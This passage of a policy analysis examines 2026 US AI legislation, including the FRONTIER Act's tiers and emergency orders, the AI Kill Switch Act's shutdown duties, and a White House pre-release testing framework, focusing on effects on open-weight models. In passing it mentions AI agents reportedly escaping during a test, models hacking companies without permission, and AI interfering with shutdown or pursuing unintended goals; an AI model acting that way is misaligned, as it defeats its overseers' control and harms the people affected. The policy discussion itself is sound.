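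The other side had commercial motives too. Microsoft and Google rent out access to open models, and Nvidia sells chips used to run them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money. These motives are a reason to check each company's claims, but they don't make either side's argument wrong.

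### From Chinese weights to safety bills

While officials were discussing these options, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, neither of which is about Chinese weights. But Anthropic and OpenAI had long supported safety rules, including licensing in some cases, and the press was now reporting that the two companies wanted restrictions on open competitors. Anyone who believed those reports had a reason to distrust proposals for safety rules as well.

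Part of this connection is documented. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics think safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Sacks posted about the closed laboratories in the same week as the talk of a ban, and Axios connected his posts to the companies' record on safety regulation. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) said on 27 July that both the White House and Congress were considering proposals "to ban or severely limit such models". Nathan Lambert feared, in the remark about dominoes quoted earlier, that a measure against Chinese models would lead to wider ones.

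The link between this general suspicion and the claim that a particular safety bill bans open source is an inference. Sacks's quoted posts are about what the laboratories want and don't mention a bill. The timing makes it plausible that people read the FRONTIER Act in light of the reports about Kimi K3, and the Examiner's phrase would have encouraged them to. But critics had called SB 1047 and the RAISE Act threats to open source long before K3 existed, so the dispute over Chinese weights can't be the label's origin. Some of the criticism also had a basis in the bills. The first critic of the FRONTIER Act whom thezvi answered objected to the regulator's power to change the thresholds, which would have been just as controversial if Moonshot had never released a model.

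## The FRONTIER Act and the power to move thresholds

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill lets a new official in the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. This rules out the objection, as stated by the critic whom thezvi answered, that a regulator could later move the thresholds to reach open models. Open developers have more reason to worry that the same official could make the duties stricter for companies the bill already covers, and that the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a particular model.

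### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) describes the draft's main threshold as $500 million in annual revenue for a company that had trained a frontier model, much like the state laws in California and New York. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

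Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, and three tiers replaced the single revenue test.

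### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a developer's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months together with those of its affiliates. Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; make no knowingly false statements in the transparency reports |
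| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register each year |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

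Fines for breaking most of these duties can reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier, so a lab with billions from investors but no sales would stay in the lowest tier.

The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether a company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. If the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has a week to give its opinion of that response. The bill itself does not forbid the company to release the model after a bad report. thezvi complained that the bill does not require catastrophic risk to be brought below some level.

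The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. It mentions publishing weights only once, as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. A company that first sells access to a model and later publishes its weights would therefore need a second transparency report. A company that publishes the weights on the first day would need only one, because making a model available for copying and modification counts as deploying it.

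### How the tiers apply to three developers

A small open-weight laboratory whose best model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties. If its next model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the laboratory earns $10 million and spends $200 million a year, it enters the lowest tier. It must then publish a short report that includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and tell the government about serious incidents.

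A laboratory could reach the middle tier sooner under the federal bill than under state law. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of New York's law earned $80 million a year and could spend $400 million a year on training without passing that state's revenue test. Over three years it would earn $240 million and spend $1.2 billion, so the federal bill would require it to have a framework and a yearly audit once it had trained a frontier model. A laboratory that earned less than about $17 million a year would need neither, however much it spent.

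A company of Meta's size that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would almost certainly be in the top tier. Its verifier would have to consider that filters on the company's servers don't apply to downloaded copies. But it would also weigh benefits, and could reasonably approve an open release that was somewhat riskier than the closed version if it also did more good. Like the state laws, the Act would not cover the company's smaller open models.

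A closed frontier lab in the top tier formally has the same duties. In practice, it must protect its weights for as long as it keeps them private, and it will probably find more incidents because it can see how customers use the model.

Neither the wording nor the structure of the bill therefore limits it to closed models. It may affect only closed models for now, if no open developer has exceeded 10^26 operations. The reply, endorsed by thezvi, that the bill does not restrict open models in practice would stop being true as soon as a company released an open model above that threshold.

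None of the statutory duties clearly requires control over copies that other people hold, so the bill as written is not a de facto ban. One of two drafting problems that matter to open developers is that the bill makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident without defining the term. A hostile official could argue that publishing weights counts, though the more natural reading is that the model has escaped the control of the people running it.

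The other problem is that the federal definition could be read to cover a start-up that only fine-tunes a very large open model. The state laws cover only someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The federal definition refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and that quantity includes the original training run. The start-up could argue that it had used little computing power itself, and it would probably win, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying the state wording.

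### Emergency orders

Section 8 is the part of the bill that could stop an open release. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power applies to every frontier developer, including small ones with no revenue.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of justifying the order. No court may review a provisional order before a final order replaces it, except on a constitutional claim.

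A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. The federal district court in Washington can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone bound by an order who breaks it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary can limit an order to "particular means or channels of access", and so could let a company keep selling access to a model while forbidding it to publish the weights. Such an order would literally ban the open release of that model for as long as it lasted. The bill would permit this if the Secretary found that the open release was the source of the danger.

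Once the weights are public, an order can do much less. It automatically extends to modified versions of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights and runs them alone isn't bound. But if a platform such as Hugging Face kept the developer's page up after learning of the order, the government could argue that it was taking part in the deployment.

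Section 8 would also restrict the government, because no federal official, including the President, could use any other means to limit a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could challenge an order like the one Anthropic received in June if the government's reason was in substantial part an imminent catastrophe. Officials could still rely on a different reason, such as espionage. The clause covers only frontier developers, so a developer below 10^26 operations would not get this protection.

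### What officials could change without Congress

The delegated-power argument is a form of the later-extension objection in which an official who dislikes open weights uses rulemaking authority without asking Congress. H.R. 9925 gives most of that authority to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints. The Under Secretary must publish each proposed rule, take public comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute.

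| What could change | Who decides | Main limits | Possible effect on open developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Under Secretary, by regulation | Increases only, with at least 180 days before they take effect | Fewer developers covered |
| Minimum contents of safety frameworks | Under Secretary, by regulation | Must concern catastrophic risk; binds only the upper two tiers | Could add duties that need control over copies |
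| What counts as a substantial modification | Under Secretary, by regulation | Must fit the definition in the bill | More or fewer transparency reports |
| Requirements for licensed verifiers | Under Secretary, by regulation | Must serve the bill's benefit-against-risk standard | Stricter or looser assessments of open releases |
| Whether a particular model may be released | Secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk; 45 days, then 90 at a time | Literal ban on that release |

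The critics' case is weakest on the thresholds. Every two years the Under Secretary must review them and publish a decision on whether to increase them. It isn't clear whether a later official could cancel an earlier increase, but if so, the thresholds would only return to the figures that Congress chose. Safety advocates have more to fear from this clause than open developers do, because an official who disliked the law could raise the thresholds until it covered hardly anyone.

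The bill has the Under Secretary write rules for companies' safety frameworks. The rules must cover nine subjects "at a minimum", including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response, and the Under Secretary must update them as appropriate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority "narrow" and says that a company's framework must conform to these minimum requirements.

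Suppose a future Under Secretary required every framework to include monitoring users after release or a way to withdraw a model from use. A closed company could comply, but an open laboratory in the middle tier could not, so the regulation would in effect ban its releases. The laboratory could argue in court that none of the nine subjects authorises this requirement. It might win, though the phrase "at a minimum" would help the government. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence stating that no rule may require a developer to control copies held by others.

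No critic seems to have published the threshold objection to H.R. 9925 in their own words, so the only source for it is a summary by thezvi, who disagrees with it. He doesn't name or quote the person he answers, and says the analysis came from someone who had asked Fable, an Anthropic model, about the bill.

The closest published criticism is from amuseonx, a conservative newsletter, in September 2026. It similarly concedes that "a garage lab does not walk into a federal licensing board on day one". Its objection is a practical one about the supply of assessors, and it doesn't object to the power to move thresholds.

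### Mowshowitz's dilemma

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, answers the threshold objection with a general argument about what any law can do. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The critics will accept a law only if it guarantees that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government later decides.
2. A law that deals with catastrophic risk must be able to stop the release of a model that would cause a catastrophe.
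3. Some open model may be such a model.
4. So no law can both satisfy the critics and deal with catastrophic risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Someone could reject the second by arguing that society should prepare for dangerous models instead of stopping them, for example by repairing software faster or stockpiling vaccines. Such measures would reduce the harm but wouldn't be certain to prevent it, and Mowshowitz could reply that relying on them in law means giving up on prevention. Someone could also reject the third premise, but that would mean denying that a dangerous open model is possible.

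The first premise is weaker because it attributes an absolute demand to everyone who worries about delegated power. A critic could accept that the government may one day have to stop an open release, but still want elected legislators to make that decision, or officials to meet a high standard of evidence first. A law can provide some of what such a critic wants.

One such design would let only Congress change the thresholds. H.R. 9925 already does this for decreases, so it meets the demand that the critic in Mowshowitz's summary seems to be making. The drawback is that a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would fall outside Section 8 and every duty in the bill. Open models may be only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so Congress would have to amend the law within about that time for the change to be useful. Obernolte called the progress of his legislation "a frustratingly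 slow process", according to Saxena. Mowshowitz tells critics to "pick at most one", but this design gives open developers a guarantee below the threshold and the public some protection above it.

A second design would limit the duties to testing before release. If a failed test blocks the release, the law literally bans that model, as Amodei's proposal would. If the developer only has to publish the results, it can still release the model, and the government gets a warning but no power to act on it.

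The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, falls between these. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate it, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

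That last rule would protect open developers against delay, which is often how a review turns into a prohibition. The agency could still tell a developer to keep its weights private. Gottheimer's bill therefore lacks the guarantee, as Mowshowitz's argument predicts, but it gives the government only about two months to act.

An expiry date is a third possibility. The June draft had one, but it applied only to the ban on state laws, not to the federal duties. Trahan told Hendrix it was a "forcing function" to make Congress examine whether the policy was working. She said Congress had never had to do that with Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts. H.R. 9925 as introduced has no such date. Congress could instead put one on the Under Secretary's rulemaking power, which would then lapse unless Congress voted to renew it. This would partly answer the fear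 that temporary controls become permanent.

The period would have to be short. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objects to three years of preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". An open laboratory could also go out of business during three years of a bad rule.

Expiry works less well for an order against a particular model. To keep a model's weights private for two years under Section 8, the Secretary would need a final order and at least seven renewals. If the Secretary missed a renewal, the developer could publish the weights the next day, and no later order could undo the release.

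The dilemma doesn't address a critic's questions about which official may stop a release, on what evidence and for how long. Such a critic would find H.R. 9925 fairly reassuring on thresholds but too open-ended on safety frameworks.

### The shortage of assessors

Another objection is that the bill would favour established companies because few organisations could do the required assessments. amuseonx compares this to bridge inspection in a city where only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months: "The shortage does the work a ban would have done." Large companies can keep an assessor on retainer and survive a delay, while a new laboratory may run out of money. The newsletter also cites a Cato Institute study in which Joshua Levine treats auditing requirements as a natural place for large companies to capture regulation.

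The claim of scarcity has some support. Gottheimer said outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, although he was arguing for his own bill, which would give the work to the government. H.R. 9925 also includes provisions for a shortage. The duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses one able to take on a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market's capacity and barriers to entry.

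But only the top tier needs a licensed verifier, and that tier consists of the incumbents, so a shortage of verifiers would at first burden OpenAI or Google more than any challenger. The shortage would hurt a challenger that entered the top tier after the system had started, because it would have only 90 days to find a verifier. If none had room, the maximum fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million in a year, or about 22% of annual revenue for a company whose revenue over three years had just passed $5 billion. A court might be lenient with a company that had tried to find a verifier, but the bill has no clause that excuses it.

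The objection is stronger in the middle tier, which amuseonx mentions but doesn't pursue. Companies in this tier need a yearly audit from a firm that has employed or contracted with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors don't need a licence, but few firms may qualify. For the hypothetical open laboratory earning $80 million a year, 80 days without an audit could in theory cost a whole year's revenue. A grace period for companies that can't find an auditor would deal with this without reducing safety much.

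The bill doesn't let the verifier decide whether a model may be released, although the comparison with a ban also assumes that it does. The verifier must, however, tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Each report must identify the failures and recommend corrections, and the developer receives a copy, so the newsletter's worry that a developer might never learn why it failed doesn't fit the bill's text either.

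Verifiers may nevertheless be cautious about open weights. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. A verifier can recommend a correction to a closed model after release but can't do much about an open one, so it has a reason to object before an open model is released.

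The newsletter's proposed remedies include published waiting times, qualification standards that a new kind of evaluator could meet, and a right to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. These remedies would help both open and closed developers.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By early December the bill appears to have had neither.

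Its sponsors were also rewriting the bill, and on 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Under the update, open developers would lose that protection against stricter state laws, even if the federal duties stayed the same. The full text was still unpublished at the end of November, so it was not yet clear whether the new version would keep the rule that thresholds can only go up.

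The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to take over the Energy and Commerce Committee. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while the White House remains Republican. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced an AI shutdown bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

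## The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. It would require companies that sell access to the most expensive AI systems to be able to turn them off. It wouldn't require this of developers that only publish weights, which nobody can turn off once other people have downloaded them. But it would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to revise the definition of a covered company every year, so officials could try to extend the definition to open developers without a new vote in Congress.

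### What a covered company would have to do

OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites that breach and the June order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The sponsors wanted a law made for the purpose.

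The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It operates such a system, or a larger system that incorporates one.
2. It makes the technology available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
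3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

DHS would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down altogether. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control broadly, as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

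Incidents during structured testing don't count. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Even if the test ended when the agents escaped, the model would fail the third condition because an unreleased model has no revenue.

After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issuance. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiration date for emergency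 orders.

Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. thezvi calls the higher figure "highly affordable" for a company whose alternative is to stop serving its model. That is true only of the largest companies, since a model would have to earn at least $7.3 billion a year to cover the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the law.

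### Why publishing weights falls outside the bill

Suppose a laboratory spends $150 million on computing to develop a model, posts the weights for anyone to download, and sells no access to it. The model is expensive enough for the bill to apply. The laboratory probably meets the first condition, because it operates the model at least while testing it. It doesn't meet the second, because people who download the weights run the model themselves rather than through an interface or service the laboratory provides. It doesn't meet the third, because it earns nothing from the model. The laboratory is therefore not a covered entity, so the shutdown duty and the emergency orders don't apply to it.

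The Act also doesn't cover people who download the model for their own use, because they don't offer it to anyone else. A start-up that fine-tunes the model and sells access to the result meets the first two conditions, but has no duties until it earns $500 million a year from those sales.

Mowshowitz writes that open models are "exempt three times over" because their developers won't be covered entities. He doesn't list the three exemptions, but he most likely means the bill's three conditions. The hosting and revenue requirements, in subsections (g)(4)(B) and (g)(4)(C), do exempt a developer that only publishes weights. The operation requirement, in (g)(4)(A), exempts few developers because nearly all of them run their own models. A separate clause, (a)(3), exempts anyone who operates a system or makes it available only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This could be the third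 exemption, but it doesn't fit most open-weight releases, since their licences usually allow business use.

A hostile official might argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism" to an interface or hosted service. That reading would be strained, because both of those leave the model on the provider's machines. Legislators can also cover open releases explicitly. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system.

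The exemptions work less well for a company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights. If the company earns $600 million a year from its hosted version, it meets all three conditions and must be able to "shut down such technology". Read literally, that could include every copy in the world. The final version of SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but Lieu's bill does not.

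DHS would more likely apply the duty only to the company's own service. The required abilities concern users and accounts, which a company has only where it runs the model, and the bill covers AI systems, not just their weights. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise a company with a successful hosted model not to publish its weights until DHS had settled the question. That would discourage releases by the companies best able to afford large open models.

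### When a cloud company hosts someone else's weights

None of the three conditions requires a company to have developed the model. A cloud company that runs another developer's open weights and sells access through an API operates the technology and offers it to others as a hosted service. The bill would therefore cover the cloud company if the model cost more than $100 million to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

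Open models can fall on either side of the first test. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which at $3.60 an hour would cost about $111 million, just over the threshold. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million for V3, which would cost about $10 million at the same price. The test is based on the computing used to *develop* a system, so DHS could reasonably include experiments and failed runs, which might add a lot to these costs.

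The revenue test is harder to meet. A company charging $2 per million tokens would need to process 250 trillion tokens a year to earn $500 million from one model. If ten unrelated hosts each earned $60 million from the same model, the bill would cover none of them, even though their combined revenue would be $600 million.

Whether a cloud company is covered also depends on what it sells. If it rents out chips and a customer installs the model on them, the customer operates the model, so the cloud company has a good argument that it is not covered. A software company that builds a product on an open model operates a system that incorporates the technology. DHS would then have to decide how much of the product's revenue comes "from such technology", which the bill doesn't explain.

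A covered host could comply fairly easily, because it can stop running a model on its own machines. The duty therefore isn't a de facto ban on hosting, unlike the White House's abandoned idea of making hosts guarantee that Chinese models were secure. An emergency order could forbid a covered host to run an open model while the order lasted, but smaller hosts and people with their own copies could keep running it.

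The bill therefore covers only developers of closed models, but it can still affect an open model through a very large host. CNBC reported Lieu's claim that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reproduced it in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The claim is correct for most open-weight models but slightly too broad.

### What it would take to extend the bill

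Under the bill, the Secretary "shall" require every covered entity to have all four shutdown abilities, so DHS would have little room to excuse those who could not comply. If the definition of a covered entity came to include anyone who publishes the weights of an expensive model, open developers could not comply. The requirement would then be a de facto ban on the open releases it covered.

Under California's SB 53, such an extension would need a new law. Lieu's bill tells DHS to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The definitions begin with "except as otherwise provided in this section", which suggests that a rule could change them. DHS must also consider how the weights of covered technology "are made available". It could treat open weights as more dangerous because nobody can recall them, or exempt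 their developers because they can't comply.

| Change | Who could make it | Effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the $100 million or $500 million test | DHS, in a yearly rule | More hosts covered, and they could comply |
| Treat a download as making the model available, and drop the revenue test | DHS might try by rule, but a court could reject it | De facto ban on most releases above the cost threshold |
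| Remove the exemption for non-commercial use | Congress | Developers could no longer escape through a restrictive licence |
| Limit the shutdown duty to copies the company runs | Congress, or DHS in how it words the duty | No duty over downloaded copies |

The change in the second row is the one that could hurt open developers. They could argue in court that "updating" a definition means keeping it current, and that DHS may not discard tests Congress wrote. A judge might well agree, especially if the new definition imposed a duty that none of the newly covered developers could perform. But the outcome is uncertain, and a developer fined $2 million a day could owe $730 million after a year. Taking the download page offline would not end the violation, because other people would still have copies.

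Developers could avoid the bill's requirements through its exemption for non-commercial use, which the bill doesn't let DHS override. A laboratory could publish its weights under a licence that forbids business use. Researchers would benefit, but the model would not qualify as open under the Open Source Initiative's definition or the EU's exemption.

Mowshowitz expects open-model advocates to fear that the definition will be changed. He replies that the government already has other tools to ban open models, so "this bill changes nothing". He doesn't name the tools, but the export controls used against Fable 5 could probably stop some open releases too. If the Commerce Department ordered an American laboratory to keep foreigners from using an unreleased model, the laboratory could not post the weights publicly, because anyone abroad could download them.

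The June order, however, covered two named models and restricted only foreigners' access. Lieu's bill would create a permanent domestic duty for every company that meets its definition, which officials could revise. The bill would therefore add a power, even if the government could sometimes get the same result by other means. Mowshowitz is right that nothing in the bill would force the White House to cover open models, but his critics worry about a White House that wants to, and the yearly review would give it a chance every year.

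CNBC reported in August that Lieu did not rule out making open-weight models "part of the alert system" later. If that meant only reporting incidents, an open developer could comply by reporting the ones it knew about. Congress could remove most of the fear of a ban by adding one sentence saying that publishing weights does not make a company a covered entity.

### The models that nobody can turn off

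People who support a kill switch complain instead that the bill favors open models. Suppose a closed model and an equally capable open one both start breaking into companies. DHS could order the closed model's developer to stop it the same day. It could give the same order to any covered host of the open model, but copies on private servers would keep running. If no host had earned $500 million from the open model, DHS could not use the bill against it at all. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, says open models get special treatment "by virtue of being inherently unsafe in this way".

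Lieu told CNBC that open weights are a "difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once they have it. He justified the bill by pointing to closed models that were already hacking other companies without permission. A shutdown law can reasonably start with systems that someone can shut down. Covering big hosts would also help somewhat with the largest open models, but less against a well-funded attacker with private hardware.

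The government could reduce that danger only by acting before release, through testing or a power to block publication. Extending the shutdown duty to open developers would do this only indirectly, by making it unlawful to publish the weights. A legislator who wanted that result would do better to propose it openly, with a test for which models are too dangerous to release.

### How critics responded

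No open-model advocate appears to have published a claim that this bill bans open source. Mowshowitz predicts the objection but quotes nobody making it. Commenting on the breach, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", but he did not mention the bill.

The published criticism is mostly about government power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a federal order would stop an attack in time. He also thinks companies might do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety, and that American developers could fall behind foreign ones. His most serious objection is that a government could abuse a kill switch for a communications technology, which he considers a threat to free speech. The Next Web reports a similar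 worry that the power could become a political weapon, since the Trump administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

The bill's text partly supports these objections. Companies would have to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or even the company's own terms of service, and the Secretary could order such a suspension after a covered incident. This would affect customers of hosted models, but not people running downloaded weights at home, because they have no account to suspend. Critics who distrust the government with this power therefore have a reason to value open models, even though the bill doesn't ban them.

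A separate Senate bill comes closer to the requirement that open developers fear. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company. As he described it, the bill might not cover free downloads, because nobody sells them, but a company that sold copies of its weights would have to build in a switch that buyers could remove. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, and Senator Rand Paul objected. In that account, Paul worried about search engines and medical software and did not mention open weights.

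### The bill's prospects

At the end of November 2026, Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu had told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The sponsors would be in a better position to reintroduce the bill. House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will co-chair a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members. Reintroducing the bill would also let the sponsors specify whether the shutdown duty covers downloaded copies and whether DHS may ever extend it to developers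 who only publish weights.

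## The White House testing framework of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 White House officials told American AI companies that a new programme for testing models before release would cover closed models but not open-weight ones. The framework reportedly exempts open models explicitly, whereas Lieu's bill spares open developers only through its definition of a covered company. The White House has not published the framework's text. The programme is voluntary, so on paper even a developer it covers may decline to take part.

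### The June order

President Trump signed the order behind the programme on 2 June 2026. BillTrack50's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists it as Executive Order 14409. Its provisions on frontier models address only the danger that people will use AI to break into computer systems. In April, Anthropic had warned that its model Mythos was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and had let only selected partners use it.

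Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

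- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- It can help the government choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't mention open or closed models. Its threshold depends on capability, not on compute or revenue, so an open model that scored high enough would qualify. Everything the order describes happens before release, so an open developer could do it too. The exemption for open models therefore came from the officials who wrote the framework.

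Section 3 ends by saying that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" presumably includes posting weights. The clause gives developers only limited protection, because it restricts only what officials may do under that section, and the order's last section says the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court.

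A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days of access, longer than the signed order allows, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days. Trump called off the first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Before the May draft, some officials had publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA approves medicines before companies may sell them, and both the draft and the signed order ruled out a similar system for AI.

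In June, the order's loudest critics called it too weak. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the order but wanted Congress to make its protections mandatory.

### What the reports agree and disagree on

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. The official said that being unclassified did not mean the White House would publish it, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg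 AI-ja*, a Croatian article in tportal based on Axios's reporting. Outsiders therefore know about the framework's scope almost entirely from unnamed people who attended the 4 August meeting or heard about it.

The reports agree that open-weight models are exempt but describe the exemption's scope differently. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that it applies to open models made by American companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes it the same way. Bloomberg reported that Chinese open-weight models are exempt, in an article published by The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, rely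 on three people and do not limit the exemption to any country. Neither does a Reuters report that cites two sources, published by The Business Times as *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*.

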